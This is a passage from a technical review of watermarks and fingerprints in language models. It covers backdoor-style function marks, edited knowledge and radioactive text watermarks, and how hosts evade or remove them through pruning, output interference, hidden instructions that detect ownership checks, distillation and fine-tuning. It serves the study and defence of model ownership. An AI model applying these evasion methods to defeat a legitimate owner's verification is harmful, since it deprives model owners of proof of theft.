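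The owner can offset some of this loss by choosing how to spread the mark. On Qwen-3-8B at 40% RIA pruning, MCEdit kept 49.8% when a formula calculated the edit and 100% when a trained hypernetwork produced it. Li, Yi and colleagues attribute such gaps to the formula-based edits concentrating the mark in fewer weights. Accepting several answers per trigger also helped. On the Llama model at 40% pruning, MCEdit's rate was 90.0% with several accepted answers and 81.4% with one. They also found that, for one trigger, an answer that had supplied nearly 40% of the successes vanished after 4-bit storage, and another rose to more than 40% in its place.

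The owner of a function watermark gets a similar margin for error by teaching the model several functions and accepting partly correct lists during verification. How much this helps against pruning is unknown.

### Why image classifiers look sturdier

Researchers report far more durable marks in image classifiers. In *ComMark*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) strip fine detail from some training images, much as JPEG compression does, and train the classifier to give them all one secret label. On CIFAR-10, the mark still worked more than 95% of the time after they pruned 90% of the weights, while every other mark tested fell below 50%. It survived quantisation down to 2 bits, while most of the others failed at 3 or 4 bits.

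*DeepTracer* gives accuracy alongside the mark at each level of quantisation. Yang, Chen and colleagues build secret images by shrinking and combining photographs from four categories, so that the mark uses the same features as ordinary recognition. They tested copies that a thief had trained to imitate the marked classifier:

| Bits per weight | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Mark | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Mark | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Mark |
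|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75.8% | 98.6% | 87.4% | 100% | 31.1% | 100% |
| 4 | 70.4% | 99.4% | 53.8% | 98.7% | 24.2% | 100% |
| 3 | 12.0% | 37.6% | 10.0% | 0% | 1.4% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

At 4 bits the mark is intact, but the classifier has begun to fail. At 3 bits the classifier's accuracy is about the same as guessing (10% with ten categories, 1% with a hundred). Quantisation therefore cannot remove this mark and leave a working classifier.

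Part of the contrast with language models arises because a classifier passes the watermark check by choosing one label, whereas a language model has to write a particular answer or a whole list of numbers. When every secret image has the same label, a broken classifier can pass by accident. One of the stolen copies in *ComMark* recognised only 3.7% of traffic signs but gave the secret label to 100% of the marked images, as it would if it gave that label to almost every image. The zeros at 2 bits in *DeepTracer* presumably arose because the ruined copies settled on some other label. A mark's success rate after 90% pruning therefore means little without the model's accuracy.

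The owners of these classifiers also chose favourable conditions. In *ComMark*, marked images made up 10% of the training data. In *DeepTracer*, the owner first trains a stand-in for a stolen copy, then keeps the 2,000 secret images that the stand-in classifies most confidently. But a large share of marked data is not enough for a mark to survive, since the function marks in the pruning test disappeared even though 20% of the training data was marked.

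Differences between the models probably matter too. The CIFAR-10 classifier in *ComMark* has about 11 million weights, far more than it needs to sort small pictures into ten categories, so many can be removed before either the mark or the accuracy suffers. A language model with seven billion weights has to store facts, grammar and programming skills in them, so a smaller share can be removed without damage.

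Function marks resemble the marks in image classifiers more than edited marks seem to, since the models had lost most of their measurable knowledge by the time pruning erased the marks. For edited marks, figures for the model's ability at 30% and 40% pruning are missing. If that ability is still high, pruning is a practical way to weaken these marks, but if it has collapsed, they last about as long as the model does, as in image classifiers.

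## Evading the check without changing the weights, and copying by distillation

A host can evade the owner's check by interfering with the model's replies, since the owner sees only those. The weights stay unchanged and still contain the mark, and this takes much less work than retraining. Someone can also avoid the mark by training a new model on the marked model's answers (distillation), because the new model may not learn the mark.

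### Sampling temperature

The simplest thing a host can change is the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. At a temperature *T* above zero, the software raises every probability to the power 1/*T*, rescales the results to add up to one, and samples a token from them. Suppose the model gives the right number in a marked list a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. It then writes the right number 94% of the time at temperature 0.8, 90% at 1 and 81% at 1.5.

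Li and colleagues extracted their function watermarks at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8, on six models with three external datasets each. The extraction success rate averaged 99.3% at 0.2 and 96.1% at 0.8. Two models marked with the programming dataset Code-Alpaca fell below 90% at 0.8, the smaller Open-LLaMA to 89.0% and Baize to 81.8%, although the paper says the rate always stayed above 90%. It also presents the test as showing that function watermarks outperform the backdoor watermark. The backdoor's success rate was lower throughout, but it fell slightly less, from 79.6% to 77.0%.

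A temperature of 0.8 is a mild test, because any value below 1 makes the model's most likely tokens even more likely. A host could use a higher temperature, though Nasery and colleagues cite earlier findings that very random sampling makes a model much less useful.

### Four weaknesses in ten schemes

Nasery and colleagues looked for ways to hide a mark that customers would hardly notice. They planted 16 or 128 marks in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 chat models with roughly one or eight billion weights. For each attack, they counted the secret questions on which the owner's check failed. They also measured how much the same interference lowered an unmarked model's scores on instruction-following, mathematics, graduate-level science and trivia. They found four weaknesses:

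- *Exact matching.* The owner looks for a fixed answer, so the host can make the software skip the model's first choice at the start of a reply. If the owner accepts the answer anywhere in the reply, this often fails, because a model that cannot open with "Paris" may write "The capital of France is Paris". Stronger versions also block similar spellings, or draft several replies in secret and block whichever word keeps recurring. Against Instructional Fingerprinting, the strongest version cut the owner's success from 100% to 12.5% even with lenient matching.
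- *Overconfidence.* Blocking first choices in every reply spoils ordinary answers, especially short factual ones. But a model that has memorised a secret answer gives it an unusually high probability. The host can interfere only when the model is suspiciously sure, which recovers most of the lost quality. Owners can't escape by planting marks less firmly, because ordinary fine-tuning then erases them more easily.
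- *Unnatural questions.* Some owners use an optimiser to find strings that draw out a particular reply, and the strings come out as gibberish. A small language model can measure each incoming question's perplexity, and the host can refuse the strange ones.
- *Statistical traces.* Some marks make a model favour certain tokens on one subject. The preference leaks into other text. When Nasery and colleagues started a model marked for medical answers on a single common word, about 35% of the resulting texts carried a significant signal. From such text, a host can learn many of the favoured tokens and make them less likely.

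The last column below gives the share of secret questions on which the check failed, as Nasery and colleagues summarise it.

| Method | What the owner relies on | Weaknesses | Evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Gibberish questions with a fixed form of reply | All four | 100% |
| Chain & Hash | Natural questions, each with a hashed answer word | Exact matching, overconfidence | 100% |
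| Perinucleus | Natural questions with unlikely but sensible answers | Exact matching, overconfidence, statistical traces | 100% |
| ImF | Natural questions, with the owner's identity hidden in the wording of the answers | Exact matching, overconfidence | 100% |
| FPEdit | Short phrase pairs edited into the weights | Exact matching | 100% |
| EditMF | Invented authors, novels and protagonists | Exact matching | 94% |
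| MergePrint | Optimised questions and trained replies | Exact matching, overconfidence, unnatural questions | 100% |
| RoFL | Optimised questions, weights unchanged | Unnatural questions | 100% |
| ProFLingo | Optimised prefixes that cause wrong answers | Unnatural questions | 100% |
| Domain-specific watermark | Favoured tokens in medical answers | Statistical traces | 65% |

Most of these attacks lowered the model's scores by less than 10%, and filtering out gibberish barely lowered them. But several of the evasion rates depend on how the owner checks. When the owner accepted the planted answer anywhere in the reply, the host evaded about 90% of FPEdit's marks and 95% of Chain & Hash's. When the owner asked EditMF's questions in several wordings and accepted one correct reply, the host evaded close to 95% of the marks on a Qwen model but only about 70% on a Llama model.

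The host evaded the medical watermark's test on 65% of answers, but this result is weaker than it looks because the other 35% still passed a test that an unmarked model would pass about 1% of the time. An owner who asks 100 questions would therefore see about 35 positive results, compared with about one from an unmarked model. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could combine questions in this way, and they consider this type of mark more secure than memorised answers.

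### Which weaknesses function marks share

Nasery and colleagues did not test function watermarks, so the following is inference from how these marks work.

Function marks depend on exact matching more than most marks do, because the model has to reproduce nine memorised numbers and a single wrong one fails a strict check. The owner can accept lists with one or two errors, as described earlier. The list's position in the reply also makes evasion harder. Nasery and colleagues interfered with fewer than 16 tokens at the start of each reply, but a Python function's name and opening line usually take up about that many, or more if the chatbot introduces the code with a sentence, so the host would have to interfere for longer. ImF's answers are also fairly long, and evading them by longer interference lowered the scores by about 5%.

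Function marks are probably overconfident too, judging by the temperature test. A model that writes nine particular numbers correctly 96% of the time while sampling must give each one a probability above 99% on average. Few models would be so sure of the numbers in an ordinary example list, so the confidence that lets the mark survive random sampling could also reveal it. A host who blocked every near-certain token would break customers' programs, because ordinary code is full of them, such as closing brackets. The host would have to single out the numbers. None of the four tests that Nasery and colleagues used measures programming, so nobody knows how much this would harm the model's code.

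One strength of the method is that its questions would probably pass a filter that looks for gibberish. For example, "Please write a `reverse_fun` function" is ordinary English apart from the function name.

The published design is vulnerable to statistical detection because all ten functions contain the same nine numbers. Nasery and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models marked with Instructional Fingerprinting, whose marks share a reply, often produce that reply when given an empty prompt. A host could similarly have a marked model write thousands of short programs and count the lists of numbers that recur. Giving every function its own random numbers would remove this clue.

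EditMF is the scheme in the study most similar to function watermarking, because its marks are also invented knowledge that the owner can ask about in several ways. Blocking the most likely first words did little against it, but drafting several replies and blocking the name that recurred worked well. A marked list would recur across drafts in the same way, so this attack would probably find it.

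Evading the check is still harder for a host than an evasion rate suggests, because one complete match of a random nine-number list is convincing evidence. Suppose a host has a 95% chance of hiding each of ten functions, and all the wordings for a function succeed or fail together. The host will then fail to hide at least one function 40% of the time.

### How owners could respond

Nasery and colleagues make four recommendations for future marks:

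1. The questions should look like those of real users.
2. The model's probabilities should not reveal the answers.
3. The check should not depend on word-for-word recall.
4. The marks should be independent, and nobody should be able to discover them by prompting the model.

Function marks largely meet the first requirement, but they fail the third and probably the second. They would come closer to meeting the fourth with separate numbers for each function.

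Hwang and colleagues work on marks that rely on statistics instead of recall. An owner can add up a faint signal over many answers, so each answer needs to carry very little. Their version favours a token only if the original model rated it almost as likely as its first choice. This should leave a host with no single reply to suppress, but the host might still attack the mark by learning which tokens it favours.

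### Evasion by hidden instructions

A host can also add instructions that the model reads before every question. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *ImF*, tested instructions with two parts. One tells the model to inspect each question for signs of an ownership check, and the other tells it to reason step by step towards a normal, sensible answer. They tried this on 15 models, each with ten marks from one of three methods. They planted the marks either with LoRA or with full fine-tuning. These are the average success rates:

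| Method | LoRA, before | LoRA, with instructions | Full fine-tuning, before | Full fine-tuning, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 82.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain & Hash | 57.3% | 24.7% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| ImF | 91.3% | 76.0% | 100% | 100% |

Instructional Fingerprinting is easy to evade because its questions include the words "this is a FINGERPRINT message". Wu and colleagues credit ImF's success to answers that make sense as replies. The LoRA results fit that explanation, but the full fine-tuning results do not, because Chain & Hash pairs questions with unrelated words and still lost almost nothing. How strongly the owner trained the fingerprint into the model seems to matter at least as much. When Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned the fully trained models on Alpaca, Chain & Hash fell to 74.7%, and adding the instructions lowered it to 54.7%. ImF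 went from 92.0% to 90.0%.

A function mark would probably resist these instructions, since a short, working program is already a sensible answer. A more ordinary instruction may be a bigger threat. The published carriers do not accept their data as input, so a host whose house style requires this might get a correct `reverse_fun` with no list in it, even if the host knows nothing about watermarks. The owner could test this before release.

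Surviving the instructions did not protect ImF from interference at the output, where Nasery and colleagues evaded it completely.

### Why a distilled copy lacks the function

In distillation, a new model (the student) trains on the marked model's (the teacher's) answers and picks up only what those answers contain. If nobody asked the teacher about `reverse_fun`, the training data contains no marked list, so the student cannot learn the mark. Li and colleagues needed dozens of examples of each function to teach it reliably, and an ordinary set of questions would include none.

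They concede this limitation, but argue that distillation is slow and laborious and copies only some of a model's abilities. The last point is fair. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-7b, a model with seven billion weights, on 200,000 answers from a stronger model. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, rose only from 2.64 to about 4 out of 10. But the training took only about an hour on eight graphics processors. Someone who holds the teacher's weights can also generate the answers without a provider watching for suspicious traffic.

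An owner could choose carriers that answer common requests, hoping a distiller would make the same requests, but ordinary customers would then see the marked list too.

### Text watermarks that pass to the student

A text watermark has the opposite property, because every answer carries it. Students trained on text with favoured tokens come to favour those tokens themselves, and researchers call such watermarks "radioactive". How strongly the preference passes on depends on how the watermark chooses its favoured tokens. Pan and colleagues tested the green-list scheme with lists of different kinds:

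- When the green list was fixed, 1,000 tokens of the student's writing were enough to detect the watermark, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁸.
- When the list changed with the previous token, similar evidence took 10,000 tokens.
- When it changed with the previous two, it took about a million.
- When it changed with the previous three, even a million tokens showed nothing significant.

The more the list varies, the less often the student sees each version of it. SynthID-Text, the watermark Google built into its Gemini chatbots, already became undetectable when it used the previous two tokens.

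Pan and colleagues then tried two ways to remove the inherited signal. The first was to rewrite the training answers with another model while steering it away from the suspected favoured tokens. This left no trace of the watermark but lowered the student's MT-Bench scores by 26% to 51%. The second was to train on the original answers, compare the student's predictions before and after training to estimate which tokens it had learned to favour, and make those tokens less likely whenever the student writes. This kept the scores within 5% of the untreated student's.

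They conclude that both methods eliminate the watermark, but this is doubtful for the second. With the fixed green list, the p-value after treatment was 0.082 for 1,000 tokens, 0.027 for 2,000 and 0.012 for 3,000. This steady fall means that a weak signal remains. If it continues at the same rate, 10,000 tokens would give a p-value of about 0.00002, so an owner with enough text could still detect the copy.

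Someone who distills from several teachers may weaken the watermark signal without trying to. When Pan and colleagues mixed equal amounts of text from two teachers, one watermarked with a green list and the other with SynthID-Text, the evidence for the green list weakened from a p-value of about 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁸. Adding more teachers weakened it further, while the student's performance held steady.

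### Marks designed to survive distillation

In 2026 several groups designed marks with the student in mind. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, start from the green list but change how much each token gains. They use a stand-in for the unknown student, and adjust each token's score in proportion to

Δₜ = qₜ (gₜ − L),

where qₜ is the probability that the stand-in gives to token *t*, gₜ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and L is the total probability of all green tokens. Suppose the stand-in gives "so" 0.6, "thus" 0.3 and "hence" 0.1, and "thus" is red. L is then 0.7, and the adjustments are +0.18, −0.21 and +0.03. An ordinary green list would raise "so" and "hence" equally. The new rule mostly leaves the unlikely word alone, which protects the quality of the text. On school mathematics problems, with the teacher's accuracy held equal, the p-value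 improved from 0.09 to 0.01. That is progress, but 0.01 is still thin evidence for an accusation.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to a function mark. A second model rewrites the teacher's reasoning before the customer sees it, keeping the final answer correct and inserting a secret statement of the form "trigger = target". A student trained on enough of this reasoning learns the pair, and the owner can later check for it by asking the student about the trigger. A few questions were enough to detect the mark, with essentially no false alarms. But the pair has to recur often for the student to learn it, so a careful distiller might find it by counting repeated phrases.

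The largest test of detection, in *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), concerns a watermark in the teacher's text. The paper notes that Anthropic has watermarked the text of Claude models released since August 2026. The paper's detector, WM-Basin, collects the suspect's answers to about 1,900 questions on one subject. It calculates how a small unmarked model's weights would have to change to make those answers more likely, and does the same for text that the teacher wrote with its real secret key and with 999 decoy keys. It then removes the changes that models share on that subject and ranks the keys by how closely their changes match the suspect's. For an unrelated model, the real key would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

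The test of WM-Basin used 1,200 students of 24 kinds, distilled on mathematical reasoning, for each watermark setting. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, WM-Basin caught 79% of the students when the watermark's window was shortest, while an earlier detector that counts favoured tokens caught 29%. With the longest window, the figures were 45% and 1.3%. Most of the students WM-Basin missed had also failed to learn the mathematics.

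The detector has to question a student model about the subject it was distilled on. When Chang and colleagues asked students distilled on mathematics about code or general conversation, they found almost no sign of the watermark. Detection was also no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text was watermarked, so a distiller who draws on many sources may go undetected.

Chang and colleagues report that detection survives 8-bit storage, 10% pruning and further reinforcement learning. However, it can fail after ordinary fine-tuning. At a 5% false positive rate and the shortest window, WM-Basin detected every student before further training. After fine-tuning on unmarked text about general reasoning, it detected 3%, no better than guessing, and the students' mathematics scores had risen by 4.8 points. A detector with full access to the weights still found the signal in 92% of the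 students, but an owner who can only query the model would have missed it.

Marks that the serving software adds, such as most text watermarks and rewritten reasoning, don't help the owner of a published model, because anyone who runs the weights can leave the marks out. To mark the answers of a private copy, the owner has to train the signal into the weights, as Hwang and colleagues do.

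## Why removal is hard to resist, and how to set the balance with fidelity

The removal attacks on function marks succeed for related reasons, which fit into a short argument:

1. To preserve the model's ordinary performance, the owner confines the mark to a few inputs.
2. After releasing the weights, the owner has no control over what others do to them.
3. Someone who holds the weights can change the model's behaviour on a few inputs at little cost to its behaviour on the rest.
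4. A holder with a modest amount of data can therefore usually remove the mark.

The first two statements are hard to dispute, but the step to the conclusion is weaker, because a change that removes the mark with little compute or loss of ability may exist without the holder being able to find it. Owners can also try to deter removal by tying the mark to abilities that a thief wants or by making removal cost more than it is worth.

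### A cheap change usually exists

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) formulates watermark removal as a decision problem. Given a marked network, a region of ordinary inputs, and some secret inputs outside that region with fixed outputs, the problem is to decide whether another network below a given size matches the first on every ordinary input but gives a different output for at least one secret input.

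An attacker can remove the watermark without changing the network's outputs on ordinary inputs if the size limit leaves a little room. Suppose the ordinary inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the secret input is 3. Adding max(0, x − 1) to the network's output changes nothing between 0 and 1 but adds 2 at x = 3. When inputs have many dimensions, the attacker can add one such term for each flat boundary of the ordinary region. Together these terms change the output everywhere outside that region, so the attacker doesn't need to know the secret inputs.

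This attack does not carry over directly to chatbots, because nobody can define exactly which questions are ordinary. It still gives owners a reason to ask questions that real customers might ask.

The question becomes very hard under a tight size limit. Wurm shows that it belongs to a class of problems of the form "is there a network such that, for every input, …", provided the new network's weights have limited precision. Wurm also conjectures that it is among the hardest in that class. A program that checks whether two networks agree tests only one candidate at a time, so an owner who tries several attacks without success learns only that those attacks fail.

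### Hiding the questions

Secrecy protects best against an attacker who tries to overwrite the functions one by one. Suppose an owner names each function with two words drawn at random from a list of 10,000, which gives 100 million possible names. In the tests described under "Removal by further training and by merging", 300 texts per function were enough to overwrite a known mark. At that rate, covering every name would take 30 billion texts, or about three trillion tokens at 100 tokens per text, which is on the scale of training a large model from scratch.

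But an attacker may not need to cover every name. A model trained on a few thousand invented names, each with a different random list, might learn to fill in example lists at random for any unfamiliar name. Li and colleagues did not test this. MEraser, an attack that trains on mismatched questions and answers, erased nine backdoor marks without using their triggers. Secrecy also weakens whenever the owner checks a suspect model, because the model's host sees the questions.

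Some robustness claims depend on more secrecy than an owner can expect. *R-CoT* (2026) trains a model to follow an extra path of reasoning when the input contains a secret trigger, and assumes that the attacker knows neither the triggers nor how the extra path works. An owner can keep the triggers secret, but the design is public once the paper is published. Nasery and colleagues make the safer assumption that only the random choices stay secret.

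### Tying the mark to abilities that the thief wants

Several recent methods try to tie the mark to a useful skill, so that a thief cannot remove the mark without losing the skill. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) ties the mark to the internal structure of the model's reasoning steps instead of its final answers. *SAME* (2026) teaches the model a private vocabulary that fits its existing representations of meaning, so that the vocabulary shifts along with them during fine-tuning. *SEAL* stores its bits in the representations of true facts, and reports that, with access to the weights, an average of only 0.95% of the bits were wrong after removal attacks.

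Xiao and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such ties to help. For image classifiers, they measure how similar the network's internal representations of marked and ordinary inputs are in each layer, and take the lowest value. They prove that, in a simple type of network, this value sets a minimum for the overlap between the two tasks, meaning how much a weight change that affects one also affects the other. They do not prove that overlap protects the mark, but instead rely on a correlation suggested by earlier work.

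Overlap can also help an attacker. Training on deliberately wrong data changes the model a great deal, and by the formula for fading under "Removal by further training and by merging", overlap causes that change to damage the mark too. This may explain why Xiao and colleagues, by training on wrong labels, removed marks that had survived eight gentler attacks.

A sturdier mark gives the classifier an extra category made up of varied pictures from outside its normal subject. The mark still had a success rate of at least 70.15% after a thief trained a copy by imitation and then attacked that copy.

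A function mark is less closely tied to what a thief wants from the model. The thief wants it to write Python but has no use for the particular numbers in `reverse_fun`. When Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the functions, the attacker taught the model a different list. This was possible because they choose carriers whose content the owner can change without harming the code, and an attacker can change that content just as freely.

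An owner could test whether the mark is tied to the model's programming ability by removing the mark and measuring how much that ability declines. Li and colleagues did not run this test.

An owner can also make a mark last longer by accepting more damage to the model. Zhu and colleagues found that earlier classifier marks resisted removal mainly because they distorted the boundaries between categories, which also made the classifiers easier to fool. An owner who uses such a mark gives up some of the fidelity assumed in the argument.

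### Making removal cost more than it is worth

An attacker has no reason to remove a mark if doing so costs more than it saves. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) assumes an attacker who cannot afford to train an equivalent model or distil the marked one on a large scale. It argues that training an equivalent model would cost about as much as legitimate development, so an attacker who did so would not profit from theft.

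That is a good reason to ignore attackers who could build their own model, but it sets no price on cheaper attacks such as fine-tuning on a few thousand texts. Suppose the owner's check would catch a marked copy with probability *d* and an altered copy with probability *d′*, and that being caught costs the thief an amount *L*. Removal pays if

(d − d′) · L > C + Q,

where *C* is the cost of the attack and *Q* is the income lost because the altered model is worse. With a loss of $1 million and detection falling from 90% to 40%, removal is worth $500,000 to the thief. If computing costs $1,000 and poorer answers lose $100,000 in sales, the thief should remove the mark.

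In the formula, an owner can raise *d′* by adding functions, *L* by writing heavy penalties into contracts, and *Q* by choosing a mark that overlaps with useful skills. Many people who misuse a model will never learn that it carries a mark, so they won't deliberately try to remove it.

### When a mark is provably permanent

Cryptographers have proved that some programs can carry marks that nobody can remove. In *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities*, Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues (2015) mark programs that compute pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. The marked program gives altered outputs on a sparse set of hidden inputs, and the owner checks a suspect program on those inputs. A thief can't tell the hidden inputs from ordinary ones, so any program that copies the marked one on even a small share of ordinary inputs will also copy it on some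 of the hidden ones.

The proof assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs so that two programs of the same size and behaviour look alike once scrambled. Under the same assumption, a permanent mark must change at least a few outputs. If the marked and unmarked programs computed exactly the same thing, a thief could scramble the marked one, and the result would look just like a scrambled unmarked program.

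A function watermark also changes a few outputs, but it does not meet the other conditions:

- Nobody can predict a pseudorandom function's outputs from examples, whereas a thief can teach another model much of what a language model does by using its answers.
- A question about `reverse_fun` does not look like a random customer's question.
- The owner publishes the weights without scrambling them, so anyone can continue training the model.

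Such proofs were still narrow in scope nearly a decade later. *Composability in Watermarking Schemes* (2024) shows how to combine marks on cryptographic components into marks on larger cryptographic systems. It notes that provable marking seems limited to cryptographic operations such as decrypting and signing messages.

### Guarantees for neural networks

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about a language model watermark placed in the biases of the last layer. Each vocabulary token has one bias, a number that makes the token more or less likely. The owner adds independent random noise with standard deviation ε to every bias and records the noise. To check a copy's weights, the owner measures how closely the differences between its biases and the originals match the recorded noise.

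In a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, a change made without knowing the owner's noise has almost no component in the noise's direction. Christ and colleagues prove that removing the mark requires a change of length on the order of εn/√(log n), where *n* is the vocabulary size, while adding it takes a change of only about ε√n. For 50,000 tokens, ignoring constants, removal requires a change roughly 60 times as large. They measure lost quality by the size of the change.

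The proof assumes that an attacker who sees the marked biases regards the originals as normally distributed around them, with the same spread as the noise. This assumption fails for models such as Llama, which have no biases in that layer. If an owner adds biases, an attacker can delete them and recover the original layer exactly.

A second theorem covers detection from text alone, but only against attackers who change nothing except these biases. It also requires text with enough distinct tokens and enough choice at each step. Christ and colleagues leave a formal extension to wider changes for future work.

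They tested the scheme on two OPT models from Meta by adding further noise to the biases. With attack noise as strong as the mark's, detection stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. With twice as much noise and ε = 1, the quality score fell to 0 out of 100, compared with about 60 for the unmarked model, while the detector still caught at least half the texts. They did not test fine-tuning. *OpenStamp* (2026), which also writes a text watermark into the output layer, reports better resistance to fine-tuning than earlier methods but leaves detection with statistical guarantees to future work.

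Neither theorem applies to a taught function, because teaching makes a structured change across many layers and the owner detects it from a few replies. But the owner could add random noise to some weights as a separate mark, in case a court orders disclosure of the suspect's weights.

A simpler guarantee does extend to taught functions. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) concerns models that control robots, but the first step of its reasoning holds for any network trained in the same way. If no training step has a gradient longer than *G*, and the learning rates add up to at most *S*, the weights move at most *G* × *S*. With gradients no longer than 1 and 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, they move at most 0.1. If the owner can show that the mark survives every change up to that size, it will survive this training.

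However, the attacker chooses *S* by setting the number of steps and the learning rate. The paper limits its claim to moderate fine-tuning that is not aimed at the mark. Zhu and colleagues mention an earlier method, with the same limitation, that certifies marks in classifiers against small weight changes.

### Marks, defences and questions that fool everyone

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, ask when a mark of the backdoor kind can exist at all. They consider tasks with a yes-or-no answer and show that every learnable task allows at least one of the following:

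- *A watermark.* The owner has questions that look ordinary but that anyone using the marked model gets wrong unusually often. Someone who trained a separate model with the owner's resources could answer them well.
- *A defence.* A developer can train a model that recognises questions designed to fool it, or answers them mostly correctly.
- *A transferable attack.* Somebody can write ordinary-looking questions that fool every model built with comparable resources.

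The proof sets up a game between all possible marking strategies and all possible removal strategies. If the remover tends to win, the developer can use the removal strategy as a defence, running it on each batch of incoming questions and raising an alarm when its answers differ too much from the model's. If the marker tends to win, the marker's questions are a watermark, or a transferable attack if they also fool independently trained models.

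The guarantee covers only attackers with far less computing power than it takes to learn the task. If learning the task takes a computation of size *S*, the attacker must be limited to less than about √S/log S. For a task that takes a trillion operations, that means fewer than a million. Głuch and colleagues also construct a concrete watermark, but it too protects only against attackers with far too little computing power to learn the task.

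The theorem does not guarantee that a watermark exists for any given task, because one of the other two may exist instead. It also doesn't cover function watermarks, since it concerns classification and treats the mark as a set of errors, and a plausible Python function is not an error. It still gives owners reason to worry about defences, because a host who installs a good detector of trick questions, perhaps for safety, may also block the owner's check.

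A mark may be removable even if nobody can detect it. Głuch and colleagues cite a cryptographic construction of undetectable backdoors and note that standard defences against altered inputs may remove those backdoors by accident.

### Proofs that removal is possible

Some attacks on marks in generated text provably succeed. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) summarises an earlier result that an attacker can eventually erase a mark by repeatedly changing the text and keeping only the good versions. This attack needs one tool to check whether the text is still good and another to make small changes that preserve its meaning. The paper's own theorem, which assumes neither tool, shows that no scheme can both detect a mark reliably and avoid false alarms if more than half of the mark's encoded bits are effectively randomised.

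These results concern text that the attacker already has, so they don't show whether a taught function can be removed from the weights. They do apply to a host who edits replies. Almost any numbers will work in an example list, so the host can replace them all without breaking the code. The host would have to keep any numbers that the customer supplied or that the program needs, such as tax rates, and would damage some ordinary answers by misjudging which numbers matter.

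### What an owner can adjust

No theorem establishes whether taught functions can resist removal, so owners have to choose settings that help the watermark survive the attacks they expect. Most settings that improve survival also have drawbacks.

| Choice | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| More functions | More chances that one survives, and unused ones for later disputes | More marked text, and more chances that a customer finds one |
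| Larger share of marked text | The model learns the mark more firmly | More risk to ordinary skills, and a level of confidence that a host can detect |
| Longer mark | Stronger evidence, and room for wrong numbers | Lists that look odd |
| Changes to more of the weights | Less of the mark lost when someone deletes weights | More behaviour that could shift |
| Secret external data | Protection against merging with a correction trained on the same data | The owner must gather good private text |

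The owner can add functions without adding marked text by using fewer texts for each. Forty texts per function were enough for a success rate above 90% (see "Teaching the marked knowledge to the model"). The 1,000 marked texts that made up 5% of one training set could therefore teach 25 functions instead of ten. Functions learned from fewer examples may fade sooner, so the owner would need to test whether they survive fine-tuning.

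In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to memorize 24,576 pairs of questions and one-token answers, with little loss on benchmarks. To keep each answer sensible but uncommon, they skipped the most likely tokens, which together have 80% of the probability, and chose at random among the next three.

They needed large numbers partly because each answer proves little. Any independent model has at most a one-in-three chance of matching a random choice among three tokens. With *M* marks and *m* matches, the false positive rate is at most

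exp( −(2/M) · (m − M/3)² ).

If 39% of the answers survive, 39 matches out of 100 give an upper bound of 53% on the probability of a chance result, which is too high to count as evidence. With 390 matches out of 1,000, the bound falls to 0.16%. If the owner drew a function's nine numbers at random, a single match is enough, so ten such functions can suffice.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues limit the damage by pulling the model back towards the original after every training step:

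new weights = 0.25 × (weights after the step) + 0.75 × (original weights).

If a training step moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.54, the owner undoes 0.75 of the change and sets the weight to 0.51. Raising that fraction better protects the model's abilities but makes the marks harder to learn. The owner also mixes in text written by the original model to help preserve its normal behaviour. Both techniques could be used to teach functions.

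Mark length matters most when the owner accepts lists with some errors. If each number has a 90% chance of being right after retraining, independently of the others, the model gets at least seven of nine right about 95% of the time, and at least three of four right equally often. But a random list would get at least three of four right about twice in a million tries, far more often than it would get seven of nine right. The longer list is therefore much stronger evidence, and it survives retraining about as often.

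How widely the mark should be spread depends on the attack the owner expects. In the tests described under "Removal by pruning, quantisation and weight noise", a trained network that generated the edits preserved a mark better than a formula that concentrated it in fewer weights. Putting a mark in one known layer, as Christ and colleagues do, changes less of the model, but the attacker then knows where to look.

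Whether the owner should keep the external data secret depends on whether fine-tuning or merging is the greater concern. An attacker who has the dataset does little harm to the mark by fine-tuning on it, but nearly erases the mark by merging. Popular public data therefore helps against customers who fine-tune on it, while private data helps against merging. Mixing the two might give some protection against both, but the owner would have to test it.

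### How much ten functions help

Under "Removal by further training and by merging", the best estimate of what survives fine-tuning on unfamiliar data was 39% of answers. Treat this as each function's chance of survival. If the ten functions survive or fail independently, the chance that all of them vanish is

0.61¹⁰ ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7%. If they all fail together, it is 61%. They all carry the same numbers in similar code, and the same training run attacks them all, so they are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose that in a share *c* of cases a single event decides the fate of all ten, and that in the rest they are independent. The chance of losing every function is then 0.61*c* + 0.007(1 − *c*):

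| Share of cases with a common fate | Chance that all ten vanish |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 30.9% |
| 100% | 61% |

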